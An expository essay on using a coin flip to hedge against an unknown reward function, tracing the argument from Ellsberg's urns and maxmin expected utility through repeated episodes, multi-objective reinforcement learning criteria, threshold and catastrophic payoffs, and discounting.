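# Randomizing to hedge an uncertain reward when an agent acts many times

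## The coin flip as a hedge against not knowing the reward

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives rewards for them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A reward function gives each action a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Usually the agent knows the function and only has to find good actions. The problem is harder when the agent can't tell which of several candidate reward functions is the true one. An action that is excellent under one candidate may be worthless under another, so a cautious agent may hedge, giving up some of the best case to do tolerably under every candidate. The simplest hedge is to choose the action by flipping a coin.

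A caterer, the agent in this example, must send either fish or meat to a client who eats only one of them, and has no record of which. Each dinner is an episode, a complete round of action after which the agent starts again. A time step is a single moment of choice within an episode, so a five-course dinner has five. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent may meet. "Always fish" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at each dinner". For now, there is one dinner with one course.

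Economists have argued since 1961 about using a coin flip to hedge against an unknown reward. In their version, a gambler replaces the caterer and the colour of a ball replaces the client's taste.

### Risk and ambiguity

That year, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn I holds the colours in an unknown ratio, anything from no red balls to 100. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the bet is right. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. When choosing between the urns, most prefer to bet on Urn II, both when the bet is on red and when it is on black.

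No probability of drawing red from Urn I fits both answers. Someone who prefers to bet on red from Urn II seems to think that red is less than 50% likely in Urn I. The second answer suggests that they think black is also less than 50% likely there. But every ball is either red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and some people had the opposite preference or didn't care which urn they bet on. But he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that had the same result.

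Urn II is a case of risk, in which the agent knows the probabilities. Urn I is a case of ambiguity, in which the agent has no single probability distribution over the outcomes. An agent with two candidate rewards and no idea how likely each is faces ambiguity, as with Urn I. (The meaning of "ambiguity" has shifted slightly. Crooked Timber's *Daniel Ellsberg has died* points out that Ellsberg used the word for a quality of a person's information, such as its amount and reliability, that determines how much confidence the person has in any estimate.)

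### The maxmin rule

What should such an agent do? Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the answer on which most later work builds. Their player has too little information to settle on one prior, that is, one probability distribution over what may be true, and therefore keeps a whole set of them. For each bet the player works out the expected utility under every prior in the set, and the bet is worth the lowest of these figures. In symbols, a bet *f* has the value

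J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P in C },

where *C* is the set of priors and *u* the player's utility. The player picks the bet with the highest J, which is why the rule goes by the name of maxmin. If utility is simply money and the player thinks that Urn I may hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on red from that urn is worth $40, and so is a bet on black. Either bet on Urn II is worth $50. Ellsberg's majority now makes sense.

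In their published 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, and two of these axioms concern hedging. The first, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a player is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. The second restricts the independence axiom of expected utility theory to mixtures with constant bets, which pay the same whatever turns out to be true and so cannot hedge anything.

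Suppose the agent has two actions, a1 and a2, and there are two candidate rewards, r1 and r2. Under r1, a1 gives a reward of 1 and a2 gives 0. Under r2, these values are swapped. When the agent takes a1 with probability p, its expected reward is p if r1 is true and 1 − p if r2 is true, so the worst case is the smaller of the two. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2, which is a fair coin flip.

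The worst-case expected reward here is the same whether the agent takes the minimum over the two candidate rewards or over every possible prior on them. With probability q on r1, the expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1. The coin adds less when the set of priors is narrower. If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, either action alone already guarantees an expected reward of 0.4, and the coin raises this to 0.5.

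An agent with a single prior would gain nothing from tossing a coin. Its expected reward from tossing is an average of the expected rewards of a1 and a2, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. At q = 1/2 the agent is indifferent to tossing, and at any other q tossing gives a lower expected reward than choosing the better action. The case for the coin therefore depends on both ambiguity and a concern for the worst case.

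### Raiffa's reply and the objection to it

Howard Raiffa raised the coin flip in a comment criticizing Ellsberg's thought experiment. He argued that if people can toss a coin to choose the colour, they can turn Urn I into Urn II for themselves and have no reason to avoid Urn I. Ellsberg had already noted, in a footnote to his questions, that players free to choose their colour could flip a coin for it, which might change their answers.

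Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthened the argument by making the known urn slightly worse. It has 49 white balls and 51 red, and the player may bet on white. The unknown urn has green and yellow balls. A player who flips a fair coin and bets on green after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 50%, whichever color is drawn. That beats the 49% chance of drawing white, whatever the unknown urn contains, so nobody who accepts the calculation should bet on white.

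The same comparison works with rewards. Suppose for now that the agent has a third action, a0, which gives a reward of 0.49 under both r1 and r2. Without a coin, a maxmin agent takes a0, since a1 and a2 could each give a reward of 0. With a coin, it should toss to choose between a1 and a2, because this guarantees a higher expected reward than a0.

The agent loses its guarantee of 1/2 once the coin lands. If the coin shows heads, the agent is supposed to take a1, which yields 0 if r2 is the true reward, so the guarantee is 0 again. The same is true after tails, while a0 would still yield 0.49. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, a player who can revisit the choice at this point will want to keep flipping without end, and may end up betting on white after all. The plan that looked best before the toss no longer looks best after it, which decision theorists call a failure of dynamic consistency.

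An agent that can commit to the coin's result avoids this problem, but its ambiguity aversion then makes no visible difference to its behaviour. Kuzmics has shown elsewhere, using a theorem from classical statistics, that if an agent can randomize and commit to the result, any choice it makes that fits the standard models of ambiguity aversion also fits expected utility under some single prior. In the example above, the maxmin agent tosses the coin, but so might an agent that thinks r1 and r2 equally likely and is indifferent between tossing and not tossing.

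### Before and after the toss

Both sides calculate correctly, but they take the worst case at different moments. The before-the-toss value of a policy is its lowest expected total across the candidate rewards, with the expectation taken over the coin flips. The after-the-toss value is the lowest actual total across the candidate rewards once the coins have landed.

| Policy | Expected reward under r1 | Expected reward under r2 | Before-the-toss value | After-the-toss value |
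|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In general the after-the-toss value depends on how the coin falls. Here it is 0 both ways.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, traced the dispute to the timing of the randomization. Ex-ante randomization means tossing the coin before the state is realized, which here means before the ball is drawn or the true reward is revealed. It evens out the expected payoffs but leaves the final payoffs as exposed to the ambiguity as before. Ex-post randomization means tossing the coin after the state is realized. This removes the ambiguity, because the player faces a fair gamble whichever colour is drawn. The mixtures in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom are ex-post. However, Anscombe and Aumann's framework, which they used, has usually included a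 further assumption, reversal of order, under which the two timings are equally good. Accepting that assumption means accepting Raiffa's argument.

Saito compares two coin flips. The first gives a bet on red after heads and a bet on black after tails. The second pays 1 after heads and 0 after tails, whatever the ball's colour. Both offer an even chance of 1 whether the ball is red or black. Once the coin lands, however, the first leaves an ambiguous bet, while the second has a known payoff. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably prefer the second, but reversal of order rules out that preference.

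Saito dropped the assumption, put a weaker one in its place and derived a formula that gives weight to both moments. In the terms used above, the value of a policy is

δ × (before-the-toss value) + (1 − δ) × (after-the-toss value, averaged over the ways the coin may land).

δ measures the agent's attitude to early coin flips. At δ = 1 the agent reasons as Raiffa did, at δ = 0 it sees no merit in the coin, and at a negative δ it dislikes the coin. In the running example the coin is worth δ/2 and the safe action a0 is worth 0.49, so the agent tosses the coin only if δ is above 0.98. The threshold is this high because the coin beats a0 by only 0.01 at δ = 1, so the agent must give almost no weight to the after-the-toss view to prefer the coin.

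Raiffa's own version complicates the division into early and late tosses. According to Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, someone draws the ball first and the player then tosses the coin. The colour is already fixed by then, as the client's taste is when the caterer tosses a coin, so this is a late toss by Saito's definition. But a player who sees the coin before the ball still holds a bet on one colour for a while without knowing its chances. The objection therefore applies in full, because it depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Letting the agent learn the reward first doesn't help much either, because an agent that knew r1 to be true would take a1. For the hedge to last through the whole episode, either someone else must toss the coin and carry out the result, or the agent must not learn how the coin fell until the reward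 arrives.

The evidence on whether people want the coin flip is mixed. Dominiak and Schnedler offered subjects a ticket that became a bet on yellow or a bet on white, depending on a coin toss, with the colour drawn from an urn of unknown composition. They compared how much subjects valued this ticket with how much they valued a plain bet on either colour. In Saito's tabulation of the results, 6 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked the coin, 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. The sample is small, and Saito also cites a field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker that found a significant taste for randomizing. Still, Dominiak and Schnedler's result fits poorly with theories that identify ambiguity aversion with a wish to mix.

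The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues comes closer to testing the two calculations themselves. In some treatments, subjects could choose to let a coin decide their bet. A third party would toss it after the balls were drawn, and the experimenter would place the bet. Among subjects given only the standard description, 26% chose the coin. In a group that first watched a short video that calculated the chances colour by colour and showed that they were 50% each time, 67% chose it. Another group watched a similarly worded video that went through the chances by the side of the coin and showed that no winning probability could be given after heads or after tails, and 41% of them chose the coin. Among those who saw both videos, 55% did. Neither video added a fact about the payoffs. With roughly 50 people in a group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the before-the-toss calculation persuaded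 many people who had not made it for themselves, and the after-the-toss calculation persuaded fewer.

So far the caterer has tossed the coin only once. A caterer with a standing order faces the same choice every week, perhaps without ever learning what the client eats. Each dinner still has an expected value of 1/2 before the toss. A single dinner may turn out to be worthless, but a hundred tosses produce a mix of fish and meat, and if the good and bad dinners average out, the whole series may be worth something under either candidate reward. Does repetition give the agent, after the tosses, the value that a single toss has only in expectation? And does it matter whether the agent tosses again each time or lets the first toss decide every dinner?

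## What repetition does to the hedge

Suppose the caterer cooks for the same client n times, where each dinner is one episode. The client's taste, which represents the true reward, never changes, and the caterer never hears how a dinner went. The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each dinner.

An agent earns much less without feedback. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same two actions and two rewards and notes that a single observed payoff would reveal which reward is true. An agent that tosses a coin in the first episode should repeat its action if it receives 1 and switch permanently if it receives 0. Over n episodes, this earns n − 1/2 in expectation, whichever reward is true. Without feedback, an agent that takes a1 in K episodes earns K in total if r1 is true and n − K if r2 is true. These totals sum to n, so the smaller one is at most n/2.

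Three simple schedules reach that ceiling. Before any coin is tossed, each has an expected total of n/2, whichever reward is true. With the fresh coin, the agent chooses between a1 and a2 by an independent fair toss in every episode. With the single coin, it makes one fair toss at the start and repeats the chosen action in every episode. With alternation, it takes a1 and a2 in turn, without randomness. We assume for now that n is even, so that the agent takes each action equally often under alternation.

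The schedules differ in how much the total varies around n/2. An episode decided by a fair coin yields 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/4. Fresh coins are independent, so their variances add up to n/4. With a single coin, K is either 0 or n, each n/2 away from the mean, so the variance is n²/4. For a hundred dinners, the standard deviation is 5 dinners with fresh coins and 50 with a single coin.

| Schedule | Before-the-toss value | Variance of the total | Expected after-the-toss value |
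|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin | n/2 | n/4 | about n/2 − √(n/2π) |
| Single coin | n/2 | n²/4 | 0 |
| Alternation (n even) | n/2 | 0 | n/2 |

### The worst case once the coins have landed

The entry for the fresh coin in the last column takes some work. Once all the coins have landed, the worst case is the smaller of K and n − K, which equals n/2 minus the distance between K and n/2. Therefore

E[min(K, n − K)] = n/2 − E|K − n/2|.

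The last term is the mean absolute deviation of a binomial variable, the average distance between the number of heads and its expected value. Abraham de Moivre found an exact formula for it, from which Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation*, derives a full series of approximations. If each toss gives a1 with probability p, the formula is

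E|K − np| = 2ν(1 − p) × P(K = ν),

where ν is np rounded up to a whole number. For ten tosses of a fair coin, ν is 5, and exactly five heads come up with probability 252/1024, so the mean absolute deviation is 5 × 252/1024, or about 1.23. For large n it is close to √(2np(1 − p)/π), which for a fair coin is √(n/2π).

| Episodes (n) | Ceiling (n/2) | Expected after-the-toss value, fresh coin | Per episode |
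|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.77 | 0.377 |
| 100 | 50 | 46.0 | 0.460 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 4,960 | 0.496 |

The total shortfall grows with the number of tosses n, from half a dinner for one toss to about forty for 10,000. But it grows only with the square root of n, so the shortfall per episode is roughly 0.4/√n, which shrinks towards zero. Runs far below the average are also rare. With 10,000 tosses, the worst case is between 4,900 and 5,000 dinners about 95% of the time.

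So if the agent tosses the coin again in each episode, repetition hedges the reward it actually gets, not just the expected reward. Repetition also weakens the objection to Raiffa's coin. In a single episode, Saito's agent preferred the coin to the safe action a0 only if δ, the weight on the before-the-toss value, was above 0.98. If the same agent judges the total of 100 episodes, with a new toss in each, the threshold falls to about 0.75. From roughly 1,600 episodes, the agent prefers the coin to a0 even at δ = 0.

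Repetition doesn't help in this way when the agent tosses a single coin. After the toss, the n dinners are either all good or all worthless, so the agent's guarantee is 0 however large n is. An agent that considers only the value before the toss can't distinguish this from tossing a fresh coin each time.

### Doing without the coin

Alternation does at least as well as the fresh coin by either measure. For every even n, including n = 2, it guarantees exactly n/2 without depending on a coin toss. If n is odd, one action gets an extra turn and the guarantee is (n − 1)/2. Tossing a coin to decide which action gets the extra turn brings the before-the-toss value back to n/2, so randomization is worth at most half a dinner over the entire series, whereas in a single episode it provided the whole hedge.

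This is welcome wherever people have to explain their decisions. Grand-Clément remarks that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to justify to a doctor choosing treatments. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) likewise recommends memory as a substitute for randomization. Its example is an agent that can either collect or deliver, with a separate reward for each. A deterministic agent without memory must repeat one action forever and earns only that reward. If it can remember its last action, it can alternate between the two and earn both rewards.

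With discounting, where each episode counts γ times as much as the one before and γ is below 1, alternation favours whichever action goes first. If γ = 0.9 and there is no final episode, an agent that starts with a1 gets a total of 5.26 under r1 and 4.74 under r2. Flipping a fresh coin each episode gives an expected 5 under both. When γ is at least 1/2, the agent can close the gap by taking a1 whenever this does not push its discounted total under r1 above half the maximum possible, and taking a2 otherwise. When γ is below 1/2, the first episode outweighs all later ones combined, so no fixed order can balance the two totals and the agent needs the coin again.

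Flipping a fresh coin each time is still simpler, since the agent doesn't need to remember anything or know when the series will end. The argument for alternating instead also depends on the reward being fixed, because if the reward changed in step with the alternation, the agent could get nothing every time.

### Unequal stakes

Now suppose a1 gives a reward of 3 instead of 1 when r1 is true, and everything else stays the same. If the agent takes a1 with probability p, its expected reward is 3p under r1 and 1 − p under r2. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.75 per episode. A fair coin would guarantee only 0.5.

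As before, an agent that tosses the biased coin afresh in each episode falls short of the ceiling. Over n episodes, its expected after-the-toss value is about 0.75n − √(3n/(2π)), which is 68.1 for a hundred episodes, where the ceiling is 75. The agent can again reach the ceiling without a coin by taking a1 once and a2 three times in every block of four episodes, because each block then yields a total of 3 under either reward.

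Tripling the prize for a1 has made the agent take a1 half as often. The maxmin agent tries to raise the lower of the two totals, and one a1 episode now adds as much to the r1 total as three used to, so the agent can spend most of its episodes on a2. An agent that thought r1 and r2 equally likely would instead take a1 every time, since it expects 1.5 from a1 and 0.5 from a2.

Tripling r1 moves the hedge from one half to one quarter, which is sensible if the caterer's fee is three times as high for a client who gets the fish they wanted. But many reward functions serve only to rank policies, so their unit and zero point are arbitrary. As Grand-Clément notes, multiplying a single reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change its best policies. Tripling r1 therefore doesn't change what the agent should do if r1 is true, even though it changes the hedge.

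Shifting the zero point can do more damage than changing the unit. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a simulated robot that kept a set of candidate rewards and planned for the worst of them. Setting the reward of one action to zero under every candidate makes a maxmin agent choose that action, unless some alternative is better under all of them. The table below reproduces the effect with the unequal stakes. Each row changes only the unit or zero point of the candidates, so each candidate on its own still ranks all policies as before.

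| Change to each candidate | r1 pays (a1, a2) | r2 pays (a1, a2) | Maxmin probability of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| Subtract the reward of a2 | 3, 0 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the reward of a1 | 0, −3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the best available reward | 0, −3 | −1, 0 | 3/4 |
| Divide by the best available reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The hedge disappears in two of the rows. The fourth row amounts to a different, well-known rule that minimizes the largest regret, which is the gap between what the agent gets and what it could have got.

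This objection to maxmin doesn't arise in Ellsberg's urns, because $100 is worth the same to the player whichever colour comes up. An agent that averages the candidates with fixed probabilities is also sensitive to the unit, since tripling r1 makes it count three times as much. Unlike averaging, maxmin is also sensitive to the zero point. Adding a constant to one candidate can change the policy maxmin chooses, but it never changes which policy has the highest average. Maxmin therefore needs a common scale, on which a reward of 1 under r1 is as good as a reward of 1 under r2. Without one, the proportions of its hedge are meaningless. Repetition doesn't help, because more episodes only make the agent's actual choices match those proportions more closely.

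*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that rescaling and shifting every candidate reward in the same way does not change the maxmin policy, but cautions that this does not make the policy robust to rescaling each candidate separately. Adding all the separate rescalings to the set of candidates would not help. If the set contains every positive multiple of r1 and r2, some are arbitrarily close to zero, so the worst case of every policy is 0 and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

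Practical remedies set a common scale in advance. *MORAL* (2022), a method for learning to trade off several rewards, divides each reward by the total that an expert policy for that reward earns, much as in the last row of the table. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a method for training AI models on several rewards at once, is unaffected by the scale of each reward, which its designers consider useful because the scale of a learned reward is often unclear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points: the robot's initial state, the average features of the terrain it was designed for, and a measure of the total reward available. The average features performed best, which they attributed to the similarity between the test and design terrains, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. These conventions are all reasonable, but the agent's uncertainty about the reward does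 not determine which one to use.

### Two criteria in multi-objective reinforcement learning

The before-the-toss and after-the-toss values have close relatives in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to pursue several goals at once. Such an agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and a utility function u turns the list of totals G into a single number. Researchers can apply u at two points:

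- scalarized expected returns (SER): u(E[G]), the utility of the average totals;
- expected scalarized returns (ESR): E[u(G)], the average utility of the actual totals.

If we treat each candidate reward as an objective and let u take the minimum, SER is the before-the-toss value and ESR is the after-the-toss value averaged over the possible coin tosses. The multi-objective problem and the caterer's problem then have the same arithmetic, and Grand-Clément treats worst-case planning over finitely many candidates as the special case in which u is the minimum. The problems differ somewhat in meaning, because a multi-objective agent cares about all its objectives, while the caterer's client has only one taste.

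Randomizing with a coin can help under SER but never under ESR, just as it never helps an agent with a single prior. The minimum is a concave function, so SER is never lower than ESR. A coin can help under SER because the criterion averages the totals of the mixed policies before applying u. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for a concave measure of fairness. Over many episodes, the fresh coin scores well on ESR only because it nearly always produces something close to alternation.

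*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrated the choice between SER and ESR with two policies. The first has expected totals 50% higher than the second's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode. The first is better under SER and the second under ESR. The survey recommends SER if the policy will run many times and returns accumulate across episodes, and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats this advice. The single coin shows that the advice needs a further condition. A caterer who tosses once and then serves fish a hundred times has used the policy many times and accumulated the returns, but never gets the average that SER relies on.

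Mixture policies, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed for episodic tasks in 2009, meet the condition. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains that the agent draws one of several deterministic policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so that over many episodes its average return on each objective approaches the desired one. Vamplew and colleagues advised against switching policies in the middle of an episode, which would probably lead to erratic behaviour. In the caterer example, this means tossing a fresh coin before each dinner, but not before each course.

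Real agents act a limited number of times, so they fall somewhere between the two criteria. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) make this point in *It's a matter of timescale*, using workers exposed to toxic substances. One run of their policy is a month's roster. ESR fits harm that depends on a month's dose, and SER fits harm that depends on the long-run average. For harm that builds up over about 90 days, they suggest summing the doses from three runs. In the running example, with a fresh coin flip each episode, the expected worst case per episode also rises gradually, from 0 for one episode to 0.25 for three and close to 0.5 for very many.

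The choice of criterion changed the rosters that their agents learned. Under ESR, the three workers swapped tasks so that each one's monthly dose stayed near the threshold. Under SER, the agent rotated the two more experienced workers to keep their doses below the threshold and let the least experienced one take the excess. This result depends heavily on their utility function, which adds up the workers' utilities instead of counting only the worst-off worker's, as maxmin would. They present the experiment as an illustration.

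An agent that cares about actual totals can improve on independent tosses by keeping a record of past rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example in which u is again the minimum. The first step gives a reward of 4 on one of two objectives at random, and in the second the agent chooses which objective receives another 4. If it remembers the first reward, it can always choose the other objective and get a utility of 4. Without that memory, it picks the wrong objective half the time and its utility averages 2. A fair toss in the second step still has an SER of 4, because each objective's expected total is 4.

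Vamplew and Foale see it as a practical drawback that the agent must keep receiving rewards after training to maintain the record. The caterer avoids this problem because each candidate reward in the running example depends only on the action. The caterer can therefore work out the running totals under r1 and r2 from a list of past menus, without learning which total is the real one.

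## When payoffs do not add up across episodes

The fresh coin works over many episodes because the payoffs add up, so good dinners make up for bad ones. Some payoffs don't add up this way. If the client is dangerously allergic to one of the two dishes, ninety-nine good dinners don't make up for one bad one. If the caterer only has to impress the client once, one good dinner is enough. A client might also renew the contract only if at least 60 dinners out of 100 were good.

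In these cases the series of episodes succeeds or fails as a whole. An action is right if it has a payoff of 1 under the true reward, so a1 is right under r1 and a2 is right under r2. The table shows each schedule's probability of success, calculated before any coin is flipped, under whichever candidate reward is worse for that schedule. As before, the true reward is fixed, the agent gets no feedback, and there are at least two episodes.

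| The series succeeds if | Fresh coin | Single coin | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| every action is right (one wrong action is fatal) | 2^−n | 1/2 | 0 |
| at least one action is right (once is enough) | 1 − 2^−n | 1/2 | 1 |
| at least 60 of 100 actions are right | 0.03 | 1/2 | 0 |
| at least 40 of 100 actions are right | 0.98 | 1/2 | 1 |

Flipping a fresh coin before each dinner protects the allergic client through all ten dinners with probability 1/1024. Alternating serves both dishes within the first two dinners, so it never protects the allergic client, but it is certain to impress the client by the second dinner if serving the right dish once is enough.

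If more than half of the actions must be right, no schedule can guarantee a probability of success above 1/2, because any sequence of actions succeeds under at most one of the two rewards, so the two probabilities of success add up to at most 1. The single coin achieves 1/2. If half or fewer are enough, alternation always succeeds. In either case, the fresh coin is never the best of the three schedules.

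As with summed rewards, the single coin's guarantee no longer holds once the coin has landed. Repetition therefore does not answer the objection to Raiffa's coin when the threshold is high.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied payoffs that depend on how often an agent visits each state. Researchers usually calculate such a payoff from the expected frequencies, as if the agent ran infinitely many episodes. This gives the best policy for n episodes if the payoff is a sum, but for other payoffs the resulting policy can fall short. Mutti and colleagues proved that the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n, provided that a small change in the frequencies causes only a proportionally small change in the payoff.

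That condition fails when the payoff depends on a threshold. Suppose the client renews if at least half of the dinners were good. With a fair coin, the expected share of good dinners is exactly half, so a calculation based on expected frequencies gives renewal a probability of 1. The actual probability is 0.54 for 100 dinners, and it falls towards 1/2 as the number of dinners grows.

In one of Mutti and colleagues' simulations, an agent had six steps in which to visit three states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run was deterministic and used its memory of past states to visit them evenly every time, much as alternation does. The best policy for infinitely many runs chose at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly.

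### Fatal mistakes and single successes

When one mistake is fatal, an agent can have a good average across episodes and still have a poor chance of surviving them all. An agent that is safe with probability 99% in each of 100 episodes survives them all with probability 37%, which is worse than with the single coin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, to go to zero.

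In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) modelled each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and had the agent maximize the product of these payoffs. They proved that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor what to do or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, however, the rate of questions can fall to zero over time. The caterer's case is especially easy because one answer from someone who knows the client would settle the matter.

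The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of solving a task 20 times out of 20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 58.31% per attempt, and its rate for all 20 attempts was 46.89%. If each attempt had independently had a 58.31% chance of success, Astra's rate for all 20 would have been about 0.002%. Its outcomes on the same task instead look strongly correlated, because it solves some tasks almost every time and often fails at others.

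When one success is enough, the attempts should differ. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) analyses an agent that gives k answers and receives the reward of the best one. The agent may draw its answers jointly instead of independently, for instance to make them more diverse. Alternation is an extreme case, in which the second answer always differs from the first.

### A safe third action

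Suppose the caterer can again choose a0, which yields b per episode under both rewards, where b is below 1. In the fatal case, suppose one wrong dish cancels the contract and forfeits all fees, including those already earned. The caterer can avoid this by choosing a0, a dull vegetable dish that either client will accept.

| Payoff | Best worst case without a0 | a0 beats every mix if |
|---|---|---|
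| Sum of the rewards | n/2 | b > 1/2 |
| Sum of the rewards, forfeited after one wrong action | n/2 (single coin) | b > 1/2 |
| Reward of the best episode | 1 (alternation) | never |
| Success if the total over 100 episodes is at least 60 | 1/2 (single coin) | b ≥ 0.6 |

In the forfeit case, a plan that includes a1 but not a2 earns at most n under r1 and nothing under r2, so its average over the two rewards is at most n/2. The same bound holds for plans that include a2 but not a1, and a plan that includes both earns nothing under either reward. Therefore, no mix of plans can guarantee more than n/2 in expectation unless it uses a0 alone, which earns bn.

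With b at 0.49, Saito's agent takes a0 unless δ is above 0.98, the same threshold as in a single episode. Forfeiture thus removes the advantage that repetition gave the fresh coin when the fees added up across episodes.

If the only aim is to survive 100 episodes, the safe action a0 is better than the single coin only if a0's risk is below about 0.7% per episode.

At high values of b, a0 is the best choice even though it is not optimal under either r1 or r2, so an agent that considered only the actions that are optimal under some candidate would miss it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which works perfectly in every training zoo, or peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Peeking is worse in every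 training zoo, but it is better in a new zoo if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps. They proved more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible.

This doesn't depend on the maxmin rule, since the zookeeper averages over its beliefs. An agent that thought r1 and r2 equally likely would also take a0 if b were 0.6, because it would expect only 0.5 from a1 or a2.

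### Randomizing inside an episode

Rewards can also fail to add up within an episode. Suppose each episode has two steps, and at each step the agent goes left or right. The reward under r1 is 1 if the agent goes left twice, the reward under r2 is 1 if it goes right twice, and both are 0 otherwise.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step earns 1/4 in expectation under either reward. If it instead tosses once at the start of the episode and goes that way at both steps, it earns 1/2 in expectation. A biased coin at each step doesn't help, because the expected rewards are then p² and (1 − p)², and the smaller of these is at most 1/4. The gap widens with more steps. Suppose the client wants all five courses to be fish or wants all five to be meat, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent will get an average of one dinner in 32 right if it tosses before each course, but half of them if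 it tosses once per dinner.

The best unit of randomization is therefore the smallest block of behaviour whose reward adds to that of the other blocks, which here is an episode. Within an episode, one wrong step ruins the result, so the agent should commit to a direction. Rewards do add up across episodes, so the agent should toss again for each one, or alternate between left-left and right-right. This is a firmer reason for Vamplew and colleagues' advice not to switch policies mid-episode. If r1 gave 1/2 for each left step and r2 gave 1/2 for each right step, tossing at every step would be as good in expectation as tossing once per episode, since the expected total would depend only on how often the agent took each action in each state.

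An agent sometimes needs memory to commit to a direction. If going left takes the agent to a different place, it can tell from where it is which way the coin fell. But if both steps look alike, an agent without memory can't do better than 1/4.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of randomizing the behavior of simulated agents. Both reward entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. A policy-entropy bonus rewards unpredictable actions at each step, which tends to add noise around a single route. A state-entropy bonus rewards spreading visits over many states, which can lead the agent to use several routes.

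The agents trained without obstacles and were then tested in changed environments. When a large wall blocked part of a maze, agents with the state-entropy bonus reached the goal much more often. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, both bonuses helped, and the policy-entropy bonus helped slightly more. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two bonuses, because the state-entropy agents also received some policy entropy to keep training stable.

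The state-entropy bonus can also encourage variety within an episode instead of across episodes. Ashlag and colleagues show that if training measures state entropy on one episode at a time, the agent can maximize it by always taking the same long route through as many states as possible. A single blocked passage on that route would then make the agent fail in every episode.

### How much averaging a discount factor allows

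With discounting, later episodes count for less, so even an endless series gives the fresh coin only a limited amount of averaging. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and their squares add up to 1/(1 − γ²). Each fair toss has a variance of 1/4, so the weighted average of the rewards has the variance

(1/4) × (1 − γ)² / (1 − γ²) = (1/4) × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ).

The plain average of n tosses has a variance of 1/(4n). Discounting therefore reduces variance as much as averaging over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted episodes.

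| Discount factor γ | Equivalent number of equal episodes | Expected after-the-toss value per episode, fresh coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 19 | about 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 199 | about 0.47 |

The equivalent number is almost twice the familiar 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. A higher γ does not help when a single coin toss decides every episode.

These numbers hold only when rewards add up across episodes. For other payoffs, the effect of discounting depends on what the discount represents. Discounting is often interpreted as a chance of 1 − γ that the series ends after each episode. With γ = 0.9, the series then lasts ten episodes on average, but may end after one.

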